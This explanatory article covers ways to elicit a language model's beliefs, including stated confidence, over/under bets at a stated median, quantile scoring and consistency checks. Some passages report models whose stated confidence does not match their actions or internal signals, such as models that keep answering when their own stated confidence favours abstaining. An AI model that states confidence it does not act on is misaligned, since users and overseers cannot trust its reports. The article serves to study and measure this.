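# Bets and Consistency Checks as Ways of Eliciting a Language Model's Beliefs

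## What does it mean to ask a language model for a median, an interval or a probability?

Belief elicitation means getting someone to report how likely they think something is, precisely enough to compare the report with the facts and with their other answers. Psychologists and economists have done this with people for decades, and researchers now do it with language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A model will give a probability, a range or a best guess whenever a user asks for one, but it is much less clear whether that number reflects anything that also shapes the model's other answers.

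Suppose a user asks a model for the median age at which a man who is now 25 will die, meaning the age he is as likely to outlive as not, and the model answers 80. In a fresh conversation, the user asks an over/under question about the same man by offering the model a bet, at equal stakes, on "older than 80" or "younger than 80". If 80 was the median, neither side of the bet is better than the other. If the model picks "older" nine times out of ten, it may have answered 80 only because it is a round number, and its other behaviour may fit a higher median. Or the bet may have brought out a habit that has nothing to do with the man's lifespan.

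### A belief as a distribution

To say what went wrong in such a case, it helps to treat a belief about an unknown number as a spread of probability over possible values. Let X be the man's age at death, and suppose (the figures are invented) that the belief looks like this:

| Age x | F(x), the probability that X is at most x |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05 |
| 70 | 0.25 |
| 80 | 0.50 |
| 90 | 0.80 |
| 97 | 0.95 |

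The median, interval and probability all come from F, the cumulative distribution function, which rises from 0 to 1 as x grows. The median is the age where F reaches 0.5, here 80. A percentile, or quantile, is the value below which a given share of the probability lies. Here the 5th percentile is 50 and the 95th is 97, and together they form a 90% interval. A one-sided bound is a single limit, such as the age the man has a 95% chance of exceeding, which is again 50. The probability that he dies between 70 and 90 is F(90) − F(70), or 55%. Because F determines all of these answers, asking for them separately can expose a mismatch.

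The lifespan question comes from LifeEval, a test that Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) built for *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. They told a model a person's sex and minimum age, and asked it to guess the age of death and give the probability that the guess would fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. They took the real probability from United States life tables.

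### Four ways to get at a model's uncertainty

The simplest way to find out how confident a model is in an answer is to ask it. Verbalized confidence is a probability or degree of certainty that the model writes out, such as "85%" or "almost certain". This method works with any model that produces text, including commercial ones whose internals outsiders can't inspect, and it requires only one reply.

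A language model writes in tokens, pieces of text often shorter than a word, and before each one its output layer gives every possible token a probability. Researchers usually work with the logarithms of these probabilities, called token log-probabilities. When the whole answer is one letter in a multiple-choice test, the probability of that letter can serve as a degree of confidence. Open questions are harder because the same answer can be phrased in several ways, and each phrasing takes its own share of the probability. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model asked for the capital of France, which may write "Paris" or "It's Paris". *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) makes the general objection that token log-probabilities measure uncertainty over ways of expressing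 a claim rather than over the claim itself. A partial remedy is to show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability of the option that stands for "True". *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) calls this probability P(True).

A third method is repeated sampling, which means asking the same question many times and counting how often the replies agree. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, measured confidence as the share of M sampled replies that agreed with the original answer. Nakkiran and colleagues drew 50 replies per question, grouped them by meaning, and used the share in the largest group. But replies can vary even when the model has no doubt. One of the tasks that Lin and colleagues set was to name any prime number below 208, and a model could give a different correct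 answer every time. For estimates, the more important problem is that replies can agree when the model is uncertain. A model asked for its best guess at the man's lifespan may properly reply "80" fifty times in a row while its belief ranges from 50 to 97.

Finally, a model's probability can be inferred from its choices when the better option depends on that probability. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, let models answer a question or abstain. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost λ points, and abstaining earned nothing. For a model with confidence c, answering has an expected value of c − (1 − c)λ, which is positive when c exceeds λ/(1 + λ). With a penalty of 4, the break-even point is 80%. If the model is choosing to maximize its expected score, answering then implies a confidence of at least 80%, and abstaining implies at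 most 80%. Varying the penalty can narrow the range.

### Calibration, coherence and faithfulness

An answer obtained in any of these ways can be good in several senses, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

Calibration is a property of a set of answers, not of a single answer. It is the agreement between the stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a model is well calibrated, 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70% are right, and 90% of its 90% intervals contain the true value. The share of intervals that contain the true value is called their coverage. The usual summary of calibration is expected calibration error, which is computed by sorting the answers into bands of confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each band.

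A set of answers is coherent if at least one probability distribution agrees with all of them, even if that distribution is wrong, so coherence can be checked without any facts about the world. An answer is faithful to the extent that it matches the latent belief, an unobserved degree of belief that researchers infer from many answers and use to predict further ones. These predictions can be right or wrong regardless of whether the word "belief" applies to a language model, which is a philosophical question.

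A model's answers can easily meet one of these standards and fail another. For example, a model could give 79, 80 and 81 as the 5th percentile, median and 95th percentile of age at death for every 25-year-old man. These numbers are coherent but make a very poor forecast. When Michael and colleagues asked for a guess within one year of the truth, the guesses had on average a 9.6% chance of success, so intervals this narrow would contain the true age at death about 10% of the time instead of 90%.

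A model's answers can be calibrated without being coherent. Suppose 50 healthy people each have an 80% chance of reaching the age of 80, and 50 sick people each have a 20% chance. When asked how likely each person is to reach 80, a model states 80% for the healthy people and 20% for the sick people. When asked in separate conversations how likely each person is to die before 80, it fails to distinguish the groups and states 50% for everyone. The first set of answers is calibrated because it matches each group's chances, and the second because half of the 100 people do die before 80. But the two probabilities add up to 130% for each healthy person and 70% for each sick person, instead of 100%.

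A calibrated answer can also be unfaithful. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) mentions the extreme case of a system that guesses at random on two-way questions and states 50% each time, which gives it a calibration error of zero. Suppose instead that a model knows half of the answers and guesses the rest, so that it is right on 75% of such questions. If it writes "75%" every time, its calibration error is also zero, even though it might bet differently on the questions it knows and the ones it guesses. A model can also be faithful but badly calibrated, for example if it writes "95%", bets as if the chance were 95%, and is right 60% of the time. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) notes that decision makers in general may hold miscalibrated beliefs in good faith. A good calibration score therefore doesn't show whether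 a model acts on the number it states. In the abstention test, the models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, kept answering nearly everything even when their own stated confidence made abstaining the better choice.

### Why the same model gives different answers

A language model writes a probability the same way it writes any other text. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) counted percentages in several kinds of writing and found that 100 is unusually common in newspaper articles, and that 50 is more common in books and Reddit comments than in scientific papers. They also asked six commercial models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same 250 trivia questions in different social settings. In one, the model played an employee trying to impress a boss, and in another it played a suspect facing an interrogator. Calibration varied drastically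 between settings. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), instruction-tuned models are also significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the same answer comes from the user. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) treats this effect as a basic cause of their miscalibration.

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one direction in a model's internal activity encodes well-calibrated information about whether an answer is right, and another encodes the confidence the model writes out. The two directions are nearly at right angles (cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 would mean the same direction). A model may therefore hold a usable estimate that its written number does not reflect.

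Much of the divergence comes from post-training, the stage that turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant. Base models tend to be well calibrated, and Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation. Suppose that across a batch of questions a base model gives its top answer a 70% probability, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Shifting some probability away from the top answer whenever it stands at 70% would reduce the prediction error that training minimises. After long training, no such easy improvement should remain, provided the model can predict how its own answers will be distributed. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no improvement of this kind remains. They conjecture that training reaches this point, and their experiments support the conjecture.

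Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for replies that people prefer, has no such built-in correction. It pushes probability towards whatever earns the most reward. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) compared base and post-trained models on 22,267 factual queries and found that Mistral-Nemo-12B's expected calibration error rose from 0.017 to 0.264 after post-training. The loss of calibration may be partly superficial. Kadavath and colleagues found that a single adjustment of temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the output probabilities, largely restored an early RLHF model's calibration on three tests. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) used extra training to cut calibration errors from 14–20% to 2–7%.

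Post-training affects some ways of eliciting confidence more than others, and which way is best calibrated depends on the model. In the 2023 chat models that Tian and colleagues tested, written confidence was usually better calibrated than the frequency of sampled answers. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested small instruction-tuned models on a hard ten-choice exam and found that their written confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points above their token-probability confidence, which was closer to their actual accuracy.

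Reasoning in writing before answering also changes the confidence a model states. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before replying, with ordinary counterparts built on the same underlying models. The reasoning models' written confidence was better calibrated in 33 of 36 settings. On trivia, where accuracy barely differed (73% against 72%), R1-Distill-Qwen had a calibration error of 0.042, compared with 0.129 for Qwen2.5-Instruct. Cutting the reasoning short at successive points showed that confidence rose when the model checked its answer and fell when it considered an alternative, even though the answer never changed.

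However, more reasoning can make a model's confidence less accurate. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) compared Gemini 2.5 Flash's judgments of climate statements with experts' confidence levels and found that overconfidence grew from 6% to 21.3% as the reasoning allowance rose from 0 to 384 tokens. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) likewise found that deeper reasoning made models more confident in wrong answers, o3-mini more so than Claude. Nakkiran and colleagues found the opposite error when they sampled answers from base models that reasoned through school mathematics. The most common answer was almost always right but held only a weak plurality, so counting replies made the models look less certain than they should have been.

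### Verbalized confidence from 2022 to 2026

Newer models have since replaced all the ones tested in the early studies. In May 2022 Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 to state a confidence in its answers to arithmetic problems, using its own success rate on each type of problem as the target. The written confidences did better than token probabilities on unfamiliar problems with several right answers (a mean squared error of 22.0% against 37.4%), but worse on multiplication and division. They warned that a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person, without sharing that person's beliefs. Two months later Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic showed that models of up to 52 billion parameters gave calibrated token probabilities on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. They also tried having a model write down how confident it was that it could answer a question,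 but saw no major gain in early experiments and put the idea aside.

In 2023 Tian and colleagues showed that chat models could state useful confidences without special training. On trivia questions, GPT-4's written confidence had a calibration error of 0.024, compared with 0.078 when confidence was estimated from repeated samples. Asking for several candidate answers first often improved calibration further. But Xiong and colleagues found that GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna and LLaMA 2 mostly stated confidences between 80% and 100%, typically in multiples of five, and well above their accuracy.

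That habit persists in small open models. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B on mathematics problems, and fewer than 5% of replies stated a confidence below 0.5. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, and found an average stated confidence of 88% against an accuracy of 79%. The models were most overconfident on hard questions and were underconfident on easy ones. On the lifespan test, the reasoning models' stated confidence nearly matched their chance of being right (53.5% against 54.2%), while the chat models were overconfident (66.5% against 52.8%).

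As of 2026, the confidence a language model states is informative in the strongest models but unreliable in general. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 unpublished four-choice questions to 15 commercial models and scored them by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better, and guessing blindly while stating 25% scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about level with the one human tester, who had internet access and a minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than blind guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a recent release, came last at 0.367. *ConfidenceBench* cautions that even for the strongest models, the stated number may partly reflect how the prompt frames the request and how the model follows instructions,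 rather than the model's underlying uncertainty.

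## What would a model's choice to bet above or below its own median show?

No reward or penalty depends on whether the median a model states is right. In a bet, however, which side is better depends on how likely the bettor thinks the event is. Philosophers and statisticians used this fact to measure people's beliefs almost a century before anyone asked a language model for a probability.

### Betting odds as a measure of belief

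In *On the Probability Concept*, de Finetti (1933) measured belief by prices. If a person thinks 30 lire is the right price for a ticket that pays 100 lire when an event happens, the person's betting ratio for that event is 0.30. De Finetti assumed that the person would buy or sell the ticket at that price. Someone who only had to buy could name a price below what they thought the ticket was worth. Ratios for related events must also be consistent. A person who prices 100-lire tickets on a win, a draw and a loss in the same match at 40, 20 and 30 lire will sell all three for 90 lire and have to pay out 100 whatever the result.

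According to the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, if someone believes to degree x that it will rain, a ticket that pays £1 if it rains has an expected payoff of £x, so they should pay at most £x for it. The betting interpretation turns this around and defines a person's degree of belief as the highest price they would pay. The measurement is the price at which the person switches from buying the ticket to selling it. But the step from belief to price is an assumption, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* makes clear, and the textbook ultimately rejects the definition.

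The philosopher Frank Ramsey saw some of these problems in 1926. Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014), in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, quote his view that measuring belief by bets is "fundamentally sound" but "necessarily inexact". It is inexact because an extra pound is worth less to someone who already has many, and because people may like or dislike betting for its own sake. *Ramsey’s Representation Theorem* outlines his remedy, which was to start from a proposition that the person thinks is as likely to be true as not, and whose truth doesn't matter to them apart from the bet.

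We can test whether a person gives a proposition E a probability of one half without knowing what money is worth to them. We offer them a choice between two bets. One pays a good prize if E is true and a poor prize if E is false, and the other swaps the prizes. If the person prefers the good prize but doesn't care which bet they get, they must think E is as likely to be true as false. Asking a model to bet above or below its stated median m is the same test, with "the value lies above m" as E.

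### Why a true median leaves the bettor indifferent

Let X be the unknown quantity, F its cumulative distribution function and t the threshold in the bet, and assume for now that X can't land exactly on t. The bettor has to pick a side and wins a prize G if that side is right and nothing if it is wrong. If u measures how much the bettor values an outcome, the two sides have these expected values:

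- Above: [1 − F(t)] u(G) + F(t) u(0)
- Below: F(t) u(G) + [1 − F(t)] u(0)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives [1 − 2F(t)] × [u(G) − u(0)]. The second bracket is positive for anyone who would rather have the prize than not, so which side is better depends only on F(t). "Above" is better when F(t) is less than one half, and "below" is better when it is more. At a true median m, F(m) is one half, so the difference is zero.

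If a model reliably picks "above" at the number it gave as its median, either that number isn't the median of the belief behind the choice, or something other than the chance of winning is driving the choice. How often the model picks "above" doesn't show how far off the number is, because a model that always took the side it considered more likely would pick "above" every time, whether it gave "above" a 51% or a 99% chance.

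When a quantity comes in whole units, a model can have good reason to prefer one side of its own median. Suppose a model thinks there is a 44% chance that a committee will have fewer than 8 members, an 8% chance that it will have exactly 8, and a 48% chance that it will have more. By the usual definition the median is 8, because "8 or fewer" and "8 or more" each have a chance of at least 50%. Yet "above 8" is a better bet than "below 8". *Eliciting a Median*, a template for online experiments, defines the median as the number for which the chance of less and the chance of more are each at least 50%, but no number can meet that definition if it has any probability of its own. Setting thresholds between the possible values solves the problem. This model should bet above 7.5 and below 8.5, which shows that its median is 8.

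### An example with a skewed belief

Suppose a model has a belief about how many days a planning office will take to decide an application. The belief is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the number of days follows a bell curve. The median is 50 days, and the standard deviation of the logarithm, σ, is 0.6. Because a few applications drag on for months, the mode, median and mean differ. The mode, or most likely value, is 50 × e^(−0.36), about 35 days, and the mean is 50 × e^(0.18), about 60 days.

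Suppose the model reports the mode, 35 days, when asked for its median. On the logarithmic scale, the mode lies σ² = 0.36 below the median, or 0.36/0.6 = 0.6 standard deviations, and a bell curve has about 73% of its area above that point. If the model's answers all came from this belief, it would give "more than 35 days" a probability of about 73% and bet above at even odds. A model that reported the mean would give "more than 60 days" only about 38% and bet below.

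Moving the threshold until the choice flips recovers the median without using the word. Each new threshold in this sequence, after the first two, is halfway between the highest one that drew "above" and the lowest that drew "below", rounded to a whole day:

| Threshold (days) | Probability of a longer wait | Better side |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 73% | above |
| 100 | 12% | below |
| 68 | 30% | below |
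| 52 | 47% | below |
| 44 | 58% | above |
| 48 | 53% | above |
| 50 | 50% | neither |

The check can detect this mistake only when the belief is lopsided. With σ at 0.2 instead of 0.6, the mode would be 48 days and "above" would have a 58% chance. If the belief were symmetric with a single peak, the mode, median and mean would be the same number, and a model that confused them would pass the check.

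There is some reason to expect this kind of confusion. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) trained probes, small models that read a language model's internal activity, to predict the numbers the language model would produce when continuing a series. Separate probes predicted the mean, the median and the greedy number, which is what the model writes if it always takes the most likely next token. The greedy number was harder to predict precisely. The paper hypothesizes that this number is a by-product of writing token by token rather than an explicit function of the model's distribution.

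The planning example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the model gives each reply with the probability it assigns to that wait, and each whole number is a single token. The greedy reply is then the mode, 35. If the model instead writes one digit at a time, the most likely first digit is 1, at about 17%, because it covers both 10–19 and 100–199 days. The digit 3 is next, at 16%. Choosing the most likely digit at each later step produces 100, which the wait has only a 12% chance of exceeding. However, a model asked for a median may work one out, in which case its replies needn't follow these probabilities.

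### How to run the test

No one appears to have published an experiment in which language models were asked to bet above or below their own stated medians. Similar experiments exist, though, and a good protocol can draw on their methods.

An experimenter would first ask for the model's median separately from the bets. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) did this for probabilities, with a belief prompt that contained the evidence and the event but no actions or payoffs. The experimenters ran the prompt five times per case in a separate context and averaged the answers. For a median, an experimenter could take the middle one of several replies. The experimenter would then offer the bets in new conversations with the same background information. If the model could see that it had already answered "35", it could say that neither side of a bet was better just by applying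 the definition of a median.

The bets should come in several versions. Half should list "above" first and half "below" first, and the wording should vary, for example between "more than 35 days" and "longer than 35 days". *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models' stated confidence depends on the wording of the request, though larger models were more stable. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) recommends writing the formal problem first, generating several descriptions of it, and counting any disagreement between the model's answers to them as a violation of consistency. Andrews also suggests giving the model one role throughout a batch, such as a forecaster, since it isn't clear that different roles should share the same probabilities.

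Each version needs repeating, because a single reply may be due to chance. If a model were choosing at random, a split of 15 to 5 or wider would occur in about 4% of sets of 20 replies. But 20 replies to the same prompt can all have the same bias. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) makes this point about repeated yes-or-no questions to one model, and therefore doesn't treat the answers as independent. Spreading the 20 replies over ten wordings gives better evidence than using a single wording.

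The experimenter then moves the threshold by bisection, as in the table. With simple bisection, one mistaken "above" at 68 days would confine the rest of the search to values between 68 and 100. The experimenter can make this less likely by taking the majority of several replies at each threshold, or by running a fixed grid of thresholds and finding where the majority changes.

*Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) describes a related search without bets. When a language model answers a true-or-false question, an evaluator can add a bias to the score of one answer before the model picks the higher-scoring one. The size of the bias sets a probability threshold, and the answer shows only whether the model's hidden probability is above that threshold. This search measures the probability in the output layer, so it doesn't show whether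 the model would choose in line with that probability when a prompt describes a decision.

Changing the price instead of the threshold also reveals more of the model's distribution. A model that sees a 73% chance of a wait longer than 35 days should pay 70 for a ticket that pays 100 if the wait is that long, but refuse to pay 80. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* varied the terms in a similar way. It fixed a break-even probability p\*, kept the certain amount at 100 and set the uncertain amount at 100/p\*, so with p\* at 25% the model chose between 100 for sure and 400 if the event happened. It presented the same numbers as a bet, an insurance premium, a contract price and the cost of preventing a loss. Two more versions had no amounts and stated only how many times worse one kind of error was than the other.

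Finally, the test needs to control for a habit of favouring one answer whatever the question. One control is to ask the model to bet on whether a random whole number from 1 to 100 will be above or below 50.5. Both sides are equally likely, so if the model picks "above" 90% of the time, the same habit could explain a 90% rate at its own median. Another control is to reverse the scale. If a model's median for voter turnout is 60%, betting that turnout will be above 60% is the same as betting that the share of non-voters will be below 40%. A model that bets on its beliefs should therefore switch from "above" to "below" when the scale is reversed, whereas a model that just favours the word "above" should keep choosing it.

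### Paying for an honest median

With people, experimenters can use incentive-compatible methods, in which participants do best for themselves by reporting what they believe. *Eliciting a Median* uses a list of choices between two options. Participants state their median for a quiz score, and that number determines the row at which they switch from one option to the other. The experimenter then picks a row at random and pays according to the choice in that row. A false report changes the choice in some rows, always to the option the participant likes less.

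Kiefer (2016) proves in *Incentive-Compatible Elicitation of Quantiles* that a scheme of this type gives people an incentive to report the quantile they believe. For the median, each row has a threshold and offers the same prize either on a coin flip or if the true value is at or below the threshold. Someone who reports q gets the coin flip in rows with thresholds up to q and the bet on the value in the rows above. In the planning example, the bet on "50 days or fewer" is as good as the coin flip. The bet is better at higher thresholds and the coin flip is better at lower ones, so the best report is 50. To elicit the 95th percentile, the experimenter replaces the coin with a lottery that wins 95% of the time.

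Using a coin flip keeps risk aversion from distorting the report. If the experimenter instead paid half the prize for certain, risk-averse people would choose the sure payment in too many rows. For a prize r, their best report q would satisfy F(q) = u(r/2)/u(r). Someone whose utility u is the square root of the payment would report the value where F is about 0.71, which is 69 days instead of 50.

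But the penalty for a false report can be very small. If the rows run evenly from 0 to 200 days, a person who reports 35 instead of 50 lowers their chance of winning by less than one percentage point. The false report matters only if the random row falls between 35 and 50, and even there the bet isn't much worse than the coin.

An experimenter can also base the reward on a score, usually pinball loss for quantiles. The loss is β for every unit by which the truth is above the report, or 1 − β for every unit by which it is below. The expected loss is lowest when the report q satisfies F(q) = β. For the 95th percentile, a report that is a day too low has 19 times the loss of one that is a day too high. For the median, the two weights are equal, and the loss is half the distance between the report and the truth.

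That distance is the number of over/under bets a model would lose if it placed one at each half-day mark (35.5, 36.5 and so on) and its reported median decided the side. If it reports 35 and the decision takes 60 days, it loses the 25 bets between those values and wins all the others. A single over/under question is therefore just one of the bets that make up the score. Other scores favour other answers. Squared error is lowest at the mean, and a prize for being exactly right favours the mode, so a model that answers 60 or 35 may be sensibly reporting its mean or mode when the question was meant to ask for its median. Kiefer also notes that someone who is risk-averse may not report their true quantile when scored on it.

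The equivalent-lottery test is a similar test for probabilities. The experimenter lets a person choose between winning a prize if an event happens and winning the same prize with a known probability p, then changes p until the person is indifferent. *Eliciting ambiguity with mixing bets* (2019) calls this value of p a matching probability. *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude* (2019) shows how this extends Ramsey's method: if a person considers a lottery with n tickets fair, they give a probability of k/n to one of the first k tickets winning. The test depends on the chooser considering the lottery fair, so an experimenter would need to check this with a model that favours certain numbers.

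A language model gets nothing from any of these schemes, because the prize is only a phrase in the prompt. Unpaid bets can still be useful. *A defense of Columbo* (2010) recommends "virtual" bets to help forensic experts put a rough figure on a belief they already have. The experts say whether they would rather win a prize if a hypothesis is true or if they draw a white ball from a box of 100 balls, 90 of which are white. Kiefer's result doesn't depend on the size of the reward, although people may put in more effort for a larger one.

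The proof assumes that the chooser wants the prize. Without a prize, the bet still defines the quantity precisely. Asking for the point at which a coin flip and a bet are equally good picks out the median, even for a model that would have misread the word "median". A capable model may choose the option with the better chance because the prompt makes winning the goal, much as a student solves an exam question about a gambler. But the theorem can't guarantee that the probabilities the model uses for this choice also shape its other answers. Developers could give the model a real incentive by rewarding low pinball loss during training, but this would change the model they were trying to measure.

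### What else could decide the choice?

A choice between bets depends on what the chooser values as well as on what it believes. *Can Language Representation Models Think in Bets?* (2022) tested early models with questions that included some offering different items as prizes depending on how a coin landed. A model that valued a pen more than an aeroplane would be rational to choose the side that won the pen, even though that choice would be marked wrong under an answer key. The study therefore also scored each model's bets against its own answers about which items were worth more.

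An over/under bet avoids most of this difficulty because both sides offer the same prize. It works as long as it meets Ramsey's condition that the outcome itself doesn't matter to the chooser. The lifespan question fails that condition rather badly, since a model trained to be considerate may pick "older than 80" out of distaste for betting on a man's early death. Andrews notes that standard expected utility theory excludes cases where a prize's value depends on what happens. Planning decisions or river lengths are safer subjects than deaths. If a model leans towards the happier outcome on many unrelated questions, its beliefs probably aren't the reason.

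Risk aversion can seriously distort beliefs inferred from prices, but not those inferred from a forced choice at equal stakes. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has an exercise in which someone owns £1, has logarithmic utility for money, and can pay £0.40 for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains. If they think rain has a 50% chance, the ticket is worth £0.50 on average, but buying it would slightly lower their expected utility, so they refuse. An observer who ignored risk aversion would conclude that they thought rain less than 40% likely. In an over/under bet, both sides have the same best and worst outcomes, so the model's attitude to risk doesn't affect which side it prefers, as the derivation showed. Risk aversion matters again if the model can decline to bet.

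Ambiguity aversion, a preference for known chances over unknown ones, can distort the equivalent-lottery test. Andrews cites work by Tak and colleagues showing that language models have this preference. A model might prefer a 48% lottery to a bet on "above 50 days" and also to a bet on "below 50 days", though at least one of those bets must have a 50% chance or better. Having the model choose between the two bets instead avoids this problem if it finds both equally uncertain.

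Another objection is that offering a bet can change the belief it is meant to measure. Ramsey compared this to measuring an electric field by introducing a charge, which disturbs the field. Rabinowicz and Eriksson describe a bookie who requires you to accept a bet before telling you which side you will have. Even if you don't change your mind about the event, you will suspect that the bookie knows more than you do, and so refuse a price that matches your own belief. They conclude that a bet measures how likely someone would think the event is if they had the chance to bet on it, which can differ from what they thought before the offer.

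*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* holds that betting seems to disturb only a small, special class of beliefs, such as a person's belief that they will not bet today. Rabinowicz and Eriksson reply, in effect, that an offer to bet can carry information about anything. In an over/under test, the model picks its own side, so the offer gives no hint about which side a better-informed opponent wants. The threshold can still influence the model, for example if the model assumes that a threshold of 35 days is an expert's estimate. The experimenter can state in the prompt that a computer picked the threshold at random, and can check whether showing a threshold changes the median the model gives afterwards.

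The word "bet" may also lead a model to play the role of a gambler. Andrews cites a study by Wen which found that roles such as "biotechnology expert" made models' spending choices considerably less consistent with any single set of preferences. The remedy is to leave gambling out of some versions, as the insurance and contract versions described above do. Another option is to ask whether the wait is more likely to be longer or shorter than 50 days. De Finetti suggested that degrees of belief could rest on comparisons of this sort, with no money involved. *Language Models Prefer What They Know* (2025) showed models two questions with their own answers and asked which answer they were more confident in. If the choice flips at 50 days in a plain comparison and at 65 days in a bet, the betting language caused the difference.

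If a model's stated median m is right, neither side of a bet at m is better, and a model that has to choose will fall back on some habit, such as always saying "above". A strong preference at m is therefore compatible with m being the true median. An even split doesn't prove that m is right either, since a model that always picks the first option will also split evenly if the order of the options alternates. It is more informative to see how the choice changes as the threshold moves away from m. In the planning example, each extra day near the median lowers the chance of "above" by about 1.3 percentage points. A model with a true median of 50 and a habit of saying "above" should still switch to "below" once the threshold is a little over 50. If the model gave 50 as its median but keeps choosing "above" until 70, a tie-breaking habit is a poor explanation.

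Even if the model's choice flips cleanly at 70, it may have chosen by making a new estimate of the typical wait and comparing that with the threshold. The test has then compared two estimates, and there is no special reason to treat either as the real one. Asking directly for the probability of a wait longer than the stated median can help to decide between them. In the strongest models that *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tested, one stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of a latent belief inferred from many answers. If such a model gives 50 as its median but puts the chance of a longer wait at 70% and bets accordingly, the stated median is probably the faulty answer.

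## How can separately asked medians, bounds and percentiles be checked against each other?

An over/under bet tests a belief at one threshold. To test more of the distribution without bets, an experimenter can ask for a range, some percentiles and some probabilities in separate conversations, then check whether a single distribution could fit all the answers.

Suppose a user asks a model for a range that has a 90% chance of containing the number of weeks a bridge repair will take, and the model answers 20 to 80 weeks. In two new conversations, the model gives a 12% chance that the repair will take less than 20 weeks and a 15% chance that it will take more than 80. The repair time must fall below the range, inside it or above it, so the three probabilities should add up to 100%, but they add up to 117%.

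### Four checks

Some checks compare answers of the same kind, and others compare a range or percentile with probabilities the model states. The table lists the checks roughly from loosest to strictest. X is the repair time in weeks, q(5%) is the model's stated 5th percentile, and P is a probability it states.

| Check | Condition | Sample pair of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Order | q(5%) ≤ q(50%) ≤ q(95%) | "What is the 5th percentile of the repair time?" / "What is the median repair time?" |
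| Interval | P(X < a) + P(X > b) = 10%, for a 90% interval from a to b | "Give a range with a 90% chance of containing the repair time." / "How likely is a repair time outside 20 to 80 weeks?" (or one prompt for each tail) |
| Percentile | P(X < q(5%)) = 5% | "What is the 5th percentile of the repair time?" / "How likely is the repair to take less than 20 weeks?" |
| Restatement | q(5%) in days = 7 × q(5%) in weeks; P(X < 20) + P(X ≥ 20) = 100% | "How likely is the repair to take less than 20 weeks?" / "How likely is the repair to take 20 weeks or more?" |

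The order check catches only large errors. If the 5th and 95th percentiles are 20 and 80, any median between them passes. The bridge answers fail only the interval check, because the tails hold 27% of the probability instead of 10%.

The percentile check requires 5% in each tail, so it applies only if the model gave 20 and 80 as its 5th and 95th percentiles. A plain 90% range can split the remaining 10% unevenly, so tails of 1% and 9% would pass the interval check but fail the percentile check. The bridge answers would miss by 7 percentage points at the lower end and 10 at the upper end.

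The restatement check applies to every answer. When asked in days, the model should give a range of 140 to 560. It should give "20 weeks or more" a probability of 88%, and the one-sided bound that the repair has a 95% chance of exceeding should equal its 5th percentile. Giving the same answer to equivalent descriptions is called extensionality, and *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) treats it as a precondition for coherence. If a model's probability for an event depends on how the event is described, the event has no single probability for the other rules to constrain.

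*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) lists ten such rules for yes-or-no questions. Some link a probability to its values under different conditions. For example, the chance of finishing within 20 weeks must equal the chance of finishing that soon given a hard winter times the chance of a hard winter, plus the same product for a mild one. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) builds a whole test on this rule.

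### Arbitrage profit

We can measure the contradiction by treating the model's probabilities as prices, as de Finetti did with people's. An opponent sells the model three tickets, each of which pays 1 if the repair time falls in its part of the scale. The model pays 0.12 + 0.90 + 0.15 = 1.17. Exactly one ticket wins, so the opponent pays back 1 and keeps 0.17 whatever the repair time is. A set of bets that guarantees someone a loss at their own odds is called a Dutch book.

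The opponent would gain 1.70 if the tickets were ten times as large, so the size of the gain means little unless the stakes are limited. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) limits the total stake to 1. The three tickets here have a total stake of 3, so the gain of 0.17 is about 0.057 per unit staked.

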